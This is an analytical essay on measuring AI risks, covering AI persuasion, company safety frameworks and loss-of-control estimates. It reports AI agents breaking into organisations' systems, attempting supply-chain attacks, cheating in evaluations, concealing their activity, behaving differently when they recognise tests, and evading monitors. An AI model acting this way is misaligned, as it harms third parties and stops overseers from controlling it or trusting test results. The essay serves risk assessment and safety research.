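Even if someone established that an operation switched 950 votes, a risk estimate would still need to state how much harm that did, and persuasion isn't harmful in itself. Parties, charities and public health agencies all try to change people's minds, and the donation experiment raised money for children. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories and others in which it persuaded people to give them up. A 12-point change in opinion could be harmful or beneficial,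 depending on what people were persuaded to believe.

Analysts could try counting false claims instead. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that AI models made in their experiments and rated 19% of them as inaccurate. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation. That works out at:

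Most persuasive: 22.1 × 29.7% = 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation
Average: 5.6 × 16% = 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation

A company could compare two models by the share of their claims that are false. But this share doesn't measure harm, because a false statement about a bus timetable counts as much as one about a vaccine. It also needs a baseline, because much ordinary political advocacy is misleading too. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation, so their complaints wouldn't help an analyst find the harmful conversations.

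A fall in surveyed trust could mean either damage or healthy caution, and there is no agreed way to tell which. People who trust the news less after learning that some of it is fabricated may be judging it better. When an election is manipulated, many people would say the harm is to voters' right to choose their own government, whichever side wins. Putting a value in euros on that harm requires a political judgement that a risk analyst has no special authority to make. Valuing the harm is even harder when the concern is a gradual decline in what the public knows, with no single operation to blame.

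Fraud is easier to quantify than political influence because victims lose money. If a scammer uses AI to talk people into sending money, an insurer can count the losses and compare them with losses before AI. An assessor should therefore separate scams from political influence, even when both rely on the same model and the same persuasive skill.

### How companies and the EU treat persuasion

OpenAI listed persuasion as a tracked risk in the beta version of its safety framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Some of its models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category that month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and defines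 severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without specifying which it fails, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. This is consistent with persuasion being measurable in experiments. The "measurable" criterion requires tests of a capability that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Experiments can measure persuasive ability very well without meeting that requirement, because the steps from opinion to harm are unknown. Persuasion may also fail on severity, since few influence operations would directly kill thousands of people, and on speed, since opinions can change back.

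OpenAI still restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. Critics thought this was too little. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't even among the new "research categories", which cover capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. This objection is hard to dismiss because those categories were designed for risks whose path to harm is still unclear.

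By contrast, companies that sign the EU Code must always treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The same applies to loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The objectives of the *Code of Practice* (2025) include protecting democracy and fundamental rights, so a harm can count even if it causes no deaths. The Code also accepts estimates in words, so a signatory can assess manipulation without giving a figure.

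OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion, but a separate document the company published in May 2026, explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). The company also wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under its compliance framework, while the thresholds in its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, cover other risks.

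Google DeepMind (2025) announced a manipulation threshold for Google's main framework in September 2025. Version 3.1 of that framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google recommends only moderate security for such models because it argues that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments with human participants that measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to.

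An advantage of Google's approach is that someone keeps measuring persuasion. However, its threshold requires an estimate of expected harm, which the experiments can't provide. OpenAI avoids that problem, but its main framework no longer requires persuasion tests, even though persuasive ability is easier to test than most dangerous capabilities. A company could instead set a threshold that experiments can check directly, such as whether a model changes opinions more than professional canvassers do, and publish how many political conversations the model has each month. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments had already passed that threshold.

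## Loss of control: what can be counted so far

Few people doubt that loss of control could be disastrous, but it has no base rate, so analysts can only count precursor events. Several possible precursors occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations. Nuclear engineers have worked with near misses for decades, and their methods show what else analysts need to turn such a count into an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

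### How the nuclear regulator uses near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its accident precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Damage to a reactor's core is very rare, but lesser failures are much more common, and the programme's analysts estimate how likely each one was to end in core damage. They start from what went wrong, then use a model of the plant to work out which other safeguards would have had to fail.

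In this invented example, a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply. The core is damaged only if both emergency generators fail and the operators don't restore power in time. A single generator fails 1 time in 20, both fail 1 time in 100, and the operators fail 1 time in 20.

Both generators available: 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 2,000
One generator already out for repair: 1/20 × 1/20 = 1 in 400

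The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). In 1996, the Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power while an emergency generator was out for maintenance. The core was not damaged, but the NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. Its figure for the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, where inspectors found cracks and damage in the reactor vessel's head, was 6 in 1,000, and the core there was not damaged either.

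In the simplest version of the calculation, analysts add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose 100 reactors run for a year and have nine precursors at 1 in 100,000 and one at 1 in 1,000:

(9 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ÷ 100 = 0.0000109 per reactor-year

The single serious event accounts for over 90% of the total. The real figures are also lopsided, with two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounting for about 65% of their combined risk, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of risk.

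Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the programme's first results. Analysts read about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one about every four years. The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 were less serious, and the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one case about every 60 years for the same fleet.

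The programme had an unusual advantage because the law already required plants to report such events, penalties were severe, and the NRC had inspectors permanently on site. Sattison therefore calls compliance "virtually absolute". In 2024 plants filed 165 reports. Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported.

Sattison also says that a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough for analysts to trust that they have identified the possible accident sequences. AI has no such models. Analysts can count the incidents in which an agent acted outside its limits, but they can't yet weight them, because they can't say whether the chance of catastrophe in each was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

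### The incidents of summer 2026

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists the main cases. In July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. Before the end of July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during its own tests. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

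The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents tried to deceive real people and get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

That makes four disclosures or five breached organisations, depending on the unit. The second figure excludes AISI's failed attempts. Turning either number into a rate requires knowing how many comparable runs the laboratories carried out. Five breaches would be a rate of one in 2,000 if there were 10,000 runs, and one in 2 million if there were 10 million.

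The number of disclosures also depends on how hard people look for incidents and what they choose to publish. AISI's security team discovered its incident by noticing unusual data transfers, as nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself for such behaviour while it ran. AISI has since begun auditing past evaluations for cases it may have missed, so its count for earlier months could rise without any change in how models behave. AI laboratories have more discretion than reactor operators over what they disclose.

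A warning scale does not require a denominator. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method from intelligence agencies, with seven indicators such as deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and there is harm at scale. The scale is hard to apply, as the AISI incident shows. The incident happened in an evaluation, and behaviour seen only in research belongs at level 1. But signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and three or more indicators in a single case, and the agent in the most serious case arguably showed both. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Two careful readers could therefore place the same incident at level 1 and level 4.

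### Ten runs out of 122

The AISI incident is more useful to an analyst than the others because AISI published the number of runs. In 122 runs, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%

The interval comes from the Wilson method, a standard way of showing how far a proportion could be off by chance. AISI also reported how many runs involved each of the two models responsible, which allows a breakdown:

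| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8% is an average over whatever mixture of models AISI happened to run. If it had run all seven equally often and each had kept its observed rate, the average would have been 3.4%:

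(21% + 3% + 5 × 0%) ÷ 7 = 3.4%

The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent. One agent left material on a public website that later agents found and used, so some of the ten results may have depended on an earlier run. AISI also catalogued 19 actions in the ten runs, most of them part of a single sustained effort. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but that isn't a share of runs, because some runs included more than one action.

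The 8% rate comes from a test very different from most customers' tasks, so it is not the rate at which customers' agents misbehave. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The challenge was hard, and an error in some prompts led agents to treat it as unsolvable within the intended limits. According to OpenAI, the task prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not specify how agents could use the internet. AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was in other contexts and had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

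An analyst could still defend the narrower claim that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in roughly one run in five under these conditions. That rate is enough to justify better containment of similar tests. AISI has decided to restrict internet access and monitor evaluations as they run, so later counts won't be comparable with this one. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a more recent AISI test in which the internet was off throughout. The NRC's programme also has a comparability problem, and Sattison warns against reading overall trends from its reports because the selection criteria and models changed so much over the years.

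### One model, several rates

AISI later tested in a simulation whether models would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. With its cyber classifiers off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. If each model had 48 runs, for instance, those percentages would correspond to 14 and 3 runs, with 95% confidence intervals of 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%.

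OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Counting all the tests, there are at least four published or derivable rates for Sol alone:

| What the testers counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
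|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target, in OpenAI's test | 48% |
| Attempting to cheat, in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations | 12.6% |
| Completing an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in AISI's simulation | 6.3% |
| Taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, in AISI's July runs | 3% |

AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. It counted a run as cheating if the model pursued its goal by doing something the rules forbade or that lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

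The highest of the four rates is about 17 times the lowest. They could all be correct, because a model can overstep a target often but seldom complete a whole attack. But a company could choose the comparison that makes its new model look safer, and a critic could be just as selective.

Details of a test can also change what a rate means. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, which would have lowered the rate. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

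Rates from ordinary use would be more informative. The closest figure comes from the GPT-6 Astra system card, where OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. That ratio could mean 500 flags against 1,000 or one against two, and a flag records a suspicion that may be mistaken. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, argues that numbers from everyday tasks cannot support general claims about a model's alignment. This objection is strongest for rare, serious failures, which everyday tasks may never provoke, but everyday tasks are well suited to measuring frequent minor failures, such as deleting files without permission.

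OpenAI says it is now monitoring for misaligned behaviour across its deployments. If it published confirmed cases along with the number of tasks monitored, analysts would have data much closer to the NRC's event reports.

### How many clean runs are enough

A failure rate of one in a million sounds safe, but if customers started 10 million agent runs a day it would mean about ten failures daily. The zero-event bound, 3/n, shows how much testing it takes to rule out a higher rate:

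122 clean runs: at most 2.5%
54,000 clean runs: at most 1 in 18,000
3 million clean runs: at most 1 in a million

If one test run fails, the last claim requires about 4.7 million runs. To have a good chance of passing, the developer also needs a model whose true failure rate is well below the target. If the true rate were one in 2 million, the chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure would be only e^(−1.5), or 22%.

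Testing millions of chat replies is affordable, but testing millions of long agent runs may not be. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest network simulation cost a median of $168. Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

The runs must also be representative. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tasks that it can't solve by permitted means, and never otherwise. If such tasks make up 1 in 1,000 of its work, the overall rate is one in a million. A developer would see no failures in 3 million tests if every task were solvable, but would expect about ten in 10,000 tests on unsolvable tasks. The developer could then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the measured rate by the share of such tasks in real use. This takes far fewer tests, but only works if the developer already suspects which tasks are dangerous. AISI considers information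 from earlier incidents valuable for identifying those tasks, and says that spotting failures no previous model has shown remains an open technical question.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast a model's behaviour across more queries than a developer can test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce the behaviour on any one attempt, instead of recording whether it did. Most queries have a negligible probability, but a few have a much higher one. They found that the highest value grows with the size of the sample, regularly enough to forecast.

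Their approach uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the relationship is roughly:

−log p ≈ C × n^(−k)

The developer estimates the constants C and k from the test's highest values. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds:

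100,000 queries: exponent 2.67, or 1 in 460
1 million queries: exponent 1.78, or 1 in 60
10 million queries: exponent 1.19, or 1 in 15

The developer would probably have seen no failures after asking each of the 10,000 queries once. But the forecast is that 10 million queries will include one that triggers the behaviour about once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, and their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. That is good evidence that rare failures follow a pattern, though it doesn't guarantee that the pattern continues at 100,000 or a million times as many.

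The forecast also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of those the model will receive. This assumption fails if users deliberately search for a weakness or customers start giving the model a new kind of work. Forecasts are harder to make for agents. A developer can calculate the chance of a particular short text from the model's output probabilities, without sampling a million responses. There is no equally direct way to calculate the chance that an agent's run ends in a break-in, because the run may involve hundreds of actions and depend on how websites and people respond.

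### When models recognise a test

Larger samples and better extrapolation don't correct the measured rate if models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its simulated results for Astra. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, which would make the measured rate too low, or attack more freely because it takes the targets to be fictional, which would make the rate too high. Even in the July runs, where the targets were real, AISI couldn't be certain when the agent knew they were real.

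Suppose a developer collects 3 million clean runs, but the model recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only 300,000 runs then say anything about its behaviour in real use:

3 ÷ 300,000 = 1 in 100,000

The bound is ten times weaker than it appeared, and would be weaker still if the model recognised more of the tests. The developer can't simply correct for this, because it doesn't know that the model recognised 90% of them.

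Researchers can check the reasoning that models write out before they act for signs that they recognise a test. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the reply to its request for permission was probably automated. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stresses the need for auditing methods beyond reading the model's reasoning. Tests built from real work, like OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks, may be harder to distinguish from real use, although OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its results too.

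*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, describes behaviour that undermines human control as both an early warning of loss of control and a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Unlike a faulty generator in a reactor, a model may behave better during an inspection. If a newer model takes fewer unsanctioned actions in tests than the previous one, the count alone can't show whether it is safer or better at recognising tests.

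## Loss of control: attempts at an overall probability

Some researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a description of how it would come about. Counting the times an AI agent breaks out of its limits is of little use for this while nobody knows what share of those incidents would lead to a catastrophe. Physicists and engineers have made such estimates for disasters that had never happened, and their successes show what an estimate of this kind needs.

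### Three disasters estimated in advance

In the 1940s, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could set the atmosphere alight. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so a hot enough patch of air might ignite the air around it, and the reaction might spread around the planet. After the first bombs had gone off, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the answer in a 1946 Los Alamos National Laboratory report, which summarised the relevant calculations, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

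The calculation compares the rate at which burning air gains energy from nuclear reactions with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming a reaction at every collision. The losses were still larger, although the margin fell to roughly a factor of two at the highest temperatures. To reach those temperatures, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. On the report's figures, that would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium.

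The physicists could do this because laboratories had already tested the laws that govern both rates. They calculated a safety margin but no probability. The probability people remember came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts a published interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

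Particle colliders raised a different worry, that a collision might create something that would consume the Earth, such as a stable microscopic black hole. Here nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have always hit the Earth, some of them with more energy than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counted them:

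Cosmic rays at LHC energies or above: 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² = 250,000 a second
Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years: more than 3 × 10²²
Collisions planned at the LHC's two main detectors: about 2 × 10¹⁷

The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. By the zero-event bound, 3/n, the probability of disaster is at most about 1 in 33,000 per programme, which is little reassurance when the harm is the loss of everyone on Earth. The Sun, with its larger surface, has survived the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹. The survival of other stars is also better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction.

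The comparison was incomplete because a particle created by a cosmic ray moves fast and might fly through the Earth, while one created in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues addressed this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would have stopped even the fast particles, and which still exist. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, points out that CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on a different argument, that small black holes evaporate. Physicists widely accept that theory, but no experiment has directly confirmed it.

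A bound of this kind is easy to misread. Kent describes how physicists assessing an earlier American collider put the chance of disaster over its ten-year life at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸, and added that it would be safe to run for 500 million years:

500 million years = 50 million ten-year runs
50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1

Over that period, their cap would allow a near-certain catastrophe. Even over the planned ten years, it allowed up to about 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious cap allowed up to 60,000. That group withdrew its reassuring language after Kent objected.

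The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated how often a reactor's core would melt, without a natural experiment or a law that settled the matter. Analysts traced the sequences of failures that could melt a core, looked up how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and combined the rates. They estimated roughly one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, at a time when no large commercial reactor had suffered one. Reviewers later judged the study's margins of error far too narrow, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew some of its support for the study in early 1979. Weeks later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with the sort of minor fault that the study had identified as a major source of risk.

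The study was therefore better at identifying where the risk lay than at estimating its size. The commission's precursor programme later estimated a rate of severe core damage for 1969 to 1979 that was 46 times the study's 1975 figure for core melt. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a core can be badly damaged without melting, but a 46-fold difference is large for an industry that had parts lists and failure records to work from.

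AI analysts have weaker evidence of each kind. No tested law connects how developers train a model with what it will do when it has a chance to escape control, and a neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the enormous number of conversations and tasks that AI systems have completed without a catastrophe. That record has the same gap as the evidence from fast cosmic rays, because today's systems differ from the feared ones in whether they could succeed in escaping control. Nobody has found evidence that closes this gap, as white dwarfs did for particle colliders.

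### The chance that the argument is wrong

One of the physicists who wrote the LHC review, Michelangelo Mangano, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Physicists had not published any such figure. Nobody can be that sure of a piece of reasoning, however good it is, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is:

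P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, and the reader puts that at one in a thousand too:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The resulting probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so replacing the report's figure with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change it.

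The true flaw rate is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if they were all scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues suggest assigning separate probabilities to the background theory being adequate, the model built from it being adequate, and the calculations being correct, then multiplying the three.

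A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, there is a one-in-a-million chance that both are, and the probability in the example above falls back to about two in a billion. This is the best defence of CERN's change of argument, provided that readers combine the cosmic-ray argument with the evaporation argument instead of replacing one with the other.

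Ord and colleagues say that correcting an estimate for the chance that its argument is unsound matters mainly when the calculated probability is tiny. An estimate of 10% might change only to 10.001%. But this assumes that the argument is very probably sound, and few people would say that about a model of AI takeover. A reader might, for example, think a model giving a 5% chance of takeover is only 60% likely to be sound.

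If catastrophe is impossible when the model is wrong: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0% = 3%
If it is an even chance when the model is wrong: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

The reader's answer depends far more on the second term than on anything in the model, and the model provides no information about that term.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of losing control of AI from the steps that would lead to it. Carlsmith divided the scenario into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

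| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Overall result if this is 20 points lower | Overall result if this is 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
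| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Multiplying them gives the headline:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

Changing any one premise's probability by 20 percentage points changes the result by at most half. Lowering all six by 20 points gives 0.36%, and raising all six by 20 points, capped at 100%, gives 26%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's structure but differs moderately on each premise could therefore reach an answer anywhere in a roughly seventyfold range.

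The premises also differ in how much evidence there is for them. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and someone might now raise the first premise to 95%, which would bring the total to 7.5%. Setting the first two premises to 100% would bring it only to 9.9%, so faster progress alone can't explain why Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Of the remaining premises, the third and fifth could raise the total most because both start at 40%, and nobody has measured either of them.

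The method also tends to push the estimate down. Each extra premise makes the product smaller, so splitting one premise into two will usually lower the total unless the new probabilities are carefully conditioned on the earlier premises. That is hard to do. To judge the fifth premise, Carlsmith has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Governments in that world might have shut the systems down, or the damage might show that they can't. A chain of premises also describes only one route, and the risk from any other route has to be added.

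Still, readers can see exactly which step they reject, and a critic who thinks 5% is absurdly high or low has to name the premise they dispute.

### The bowtie model and its inputs

A preprint of June 2026 has more moving parts. It uses a bowtie diagram, which safety engineers draw with the feared event as the knot in the middle. The left side shows threats that could cause the event and the barriers that might stop each one. The right side shows the consequences and the barriers that might limit them. The feared event is humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070, and the model adds up six threats, each multiplied by the chance that all its barriers fail. The preprint's central inputs give:

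| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| An AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Bad values that people can no longer correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Disabled off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
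| Total | | | 12.4% |

Across 1,000 simulation runs, each drawing every input at random from a range, the median was 12.8% and the 90% interval was 11.3% to 14.4%. About a fifth of this "loss of control" is misuse, because the last row of threats is people weaponising AI.

The inputs come from other people's opinions. According to the preprint's own notes, no source directly states the range for 11 of the 17 barriers on the left side. The 50% to 70% failure rate for sandboxing (confining an AI to an isolated computer) comes partly from a web page about role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The 18% for power-seeking comes from a survey whose median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction. Other inputs draw on Carlsmith's overall figure and on the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI that doesn't share human aims.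 The preprint presents its 12.8% as consistent with expert estimates, but that agreement is unsurprising because expert estimates were among its inputs.

The interval is also narrow because of the method. When a simulation draws each of the 23 left-hand inputs independently, high draws for some usually offset low draws for others. Experts' errors may not cancel this way, because the experts read the same literature and may all be too worried or not worried enough. Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives 4.3%, and setting them all to the top gives 30%.

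The assumption that barriers fail independently matters even more. An AI that pretends to share its developers' goals faces three barriers, with failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45%. If they fail independently, all three fail 13.5% of the time. But an AI good enough at pretending to pass its training could probably also fool the monitoring. If the barriers fail together as often as the numbers allow, all three fail 45% of the time. Doing the same for every threat triples the total:

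Independent barriers: 12.4%
Barriers that fail together: 37.7%

The preprint also makes a mistake of the kind that Ord and colleagues had in mind. It gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that the barriers on the right would usually contain the harm. However, the formula behind 1.85 already multiplies by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the figure greatly understates how severe the harm would be once control is lost. Dividing by 12.8% gives about 14.5, which is above the top of the scale because the model adds up consequences that can happen together.

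This shows that the simulation added precision but no evidence, not that 12.8% is too high or too low. Someone who wants to use the diagram could drop the simulation, keep the list of threats and barriers, and ask which barriers would fail for the same reason.

### Closeness to the conditions for losing control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use a different measure, based on the idea from criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to carry it out and weak supervision. They gave 13 AI models 29 sets of tasks and scored each model on misaligned motives such as self-preservation, harmful capabilities such as hacking, and skill at evading monitoring. A model's overall score is the product of the three, so scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.096. The 13 models' overall scores ranged from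 0.06 to 0.17.

They then tested whether the score predicts failures in 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. In each case, an agent could pursue a harmful aim, and another AI model, the monitor, checked its record afterwards. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the aim and the monitor missed it. Models with higher scores had higher average failure rates (correlation 0.84).

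That correlation is strong, but it comes from only 13 models, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. Part of the agreement also comes from the design, because each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list used for the score. In at least one scenario, the agent was instructed to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program, so a failure there partly reflects obedience to that instruction.

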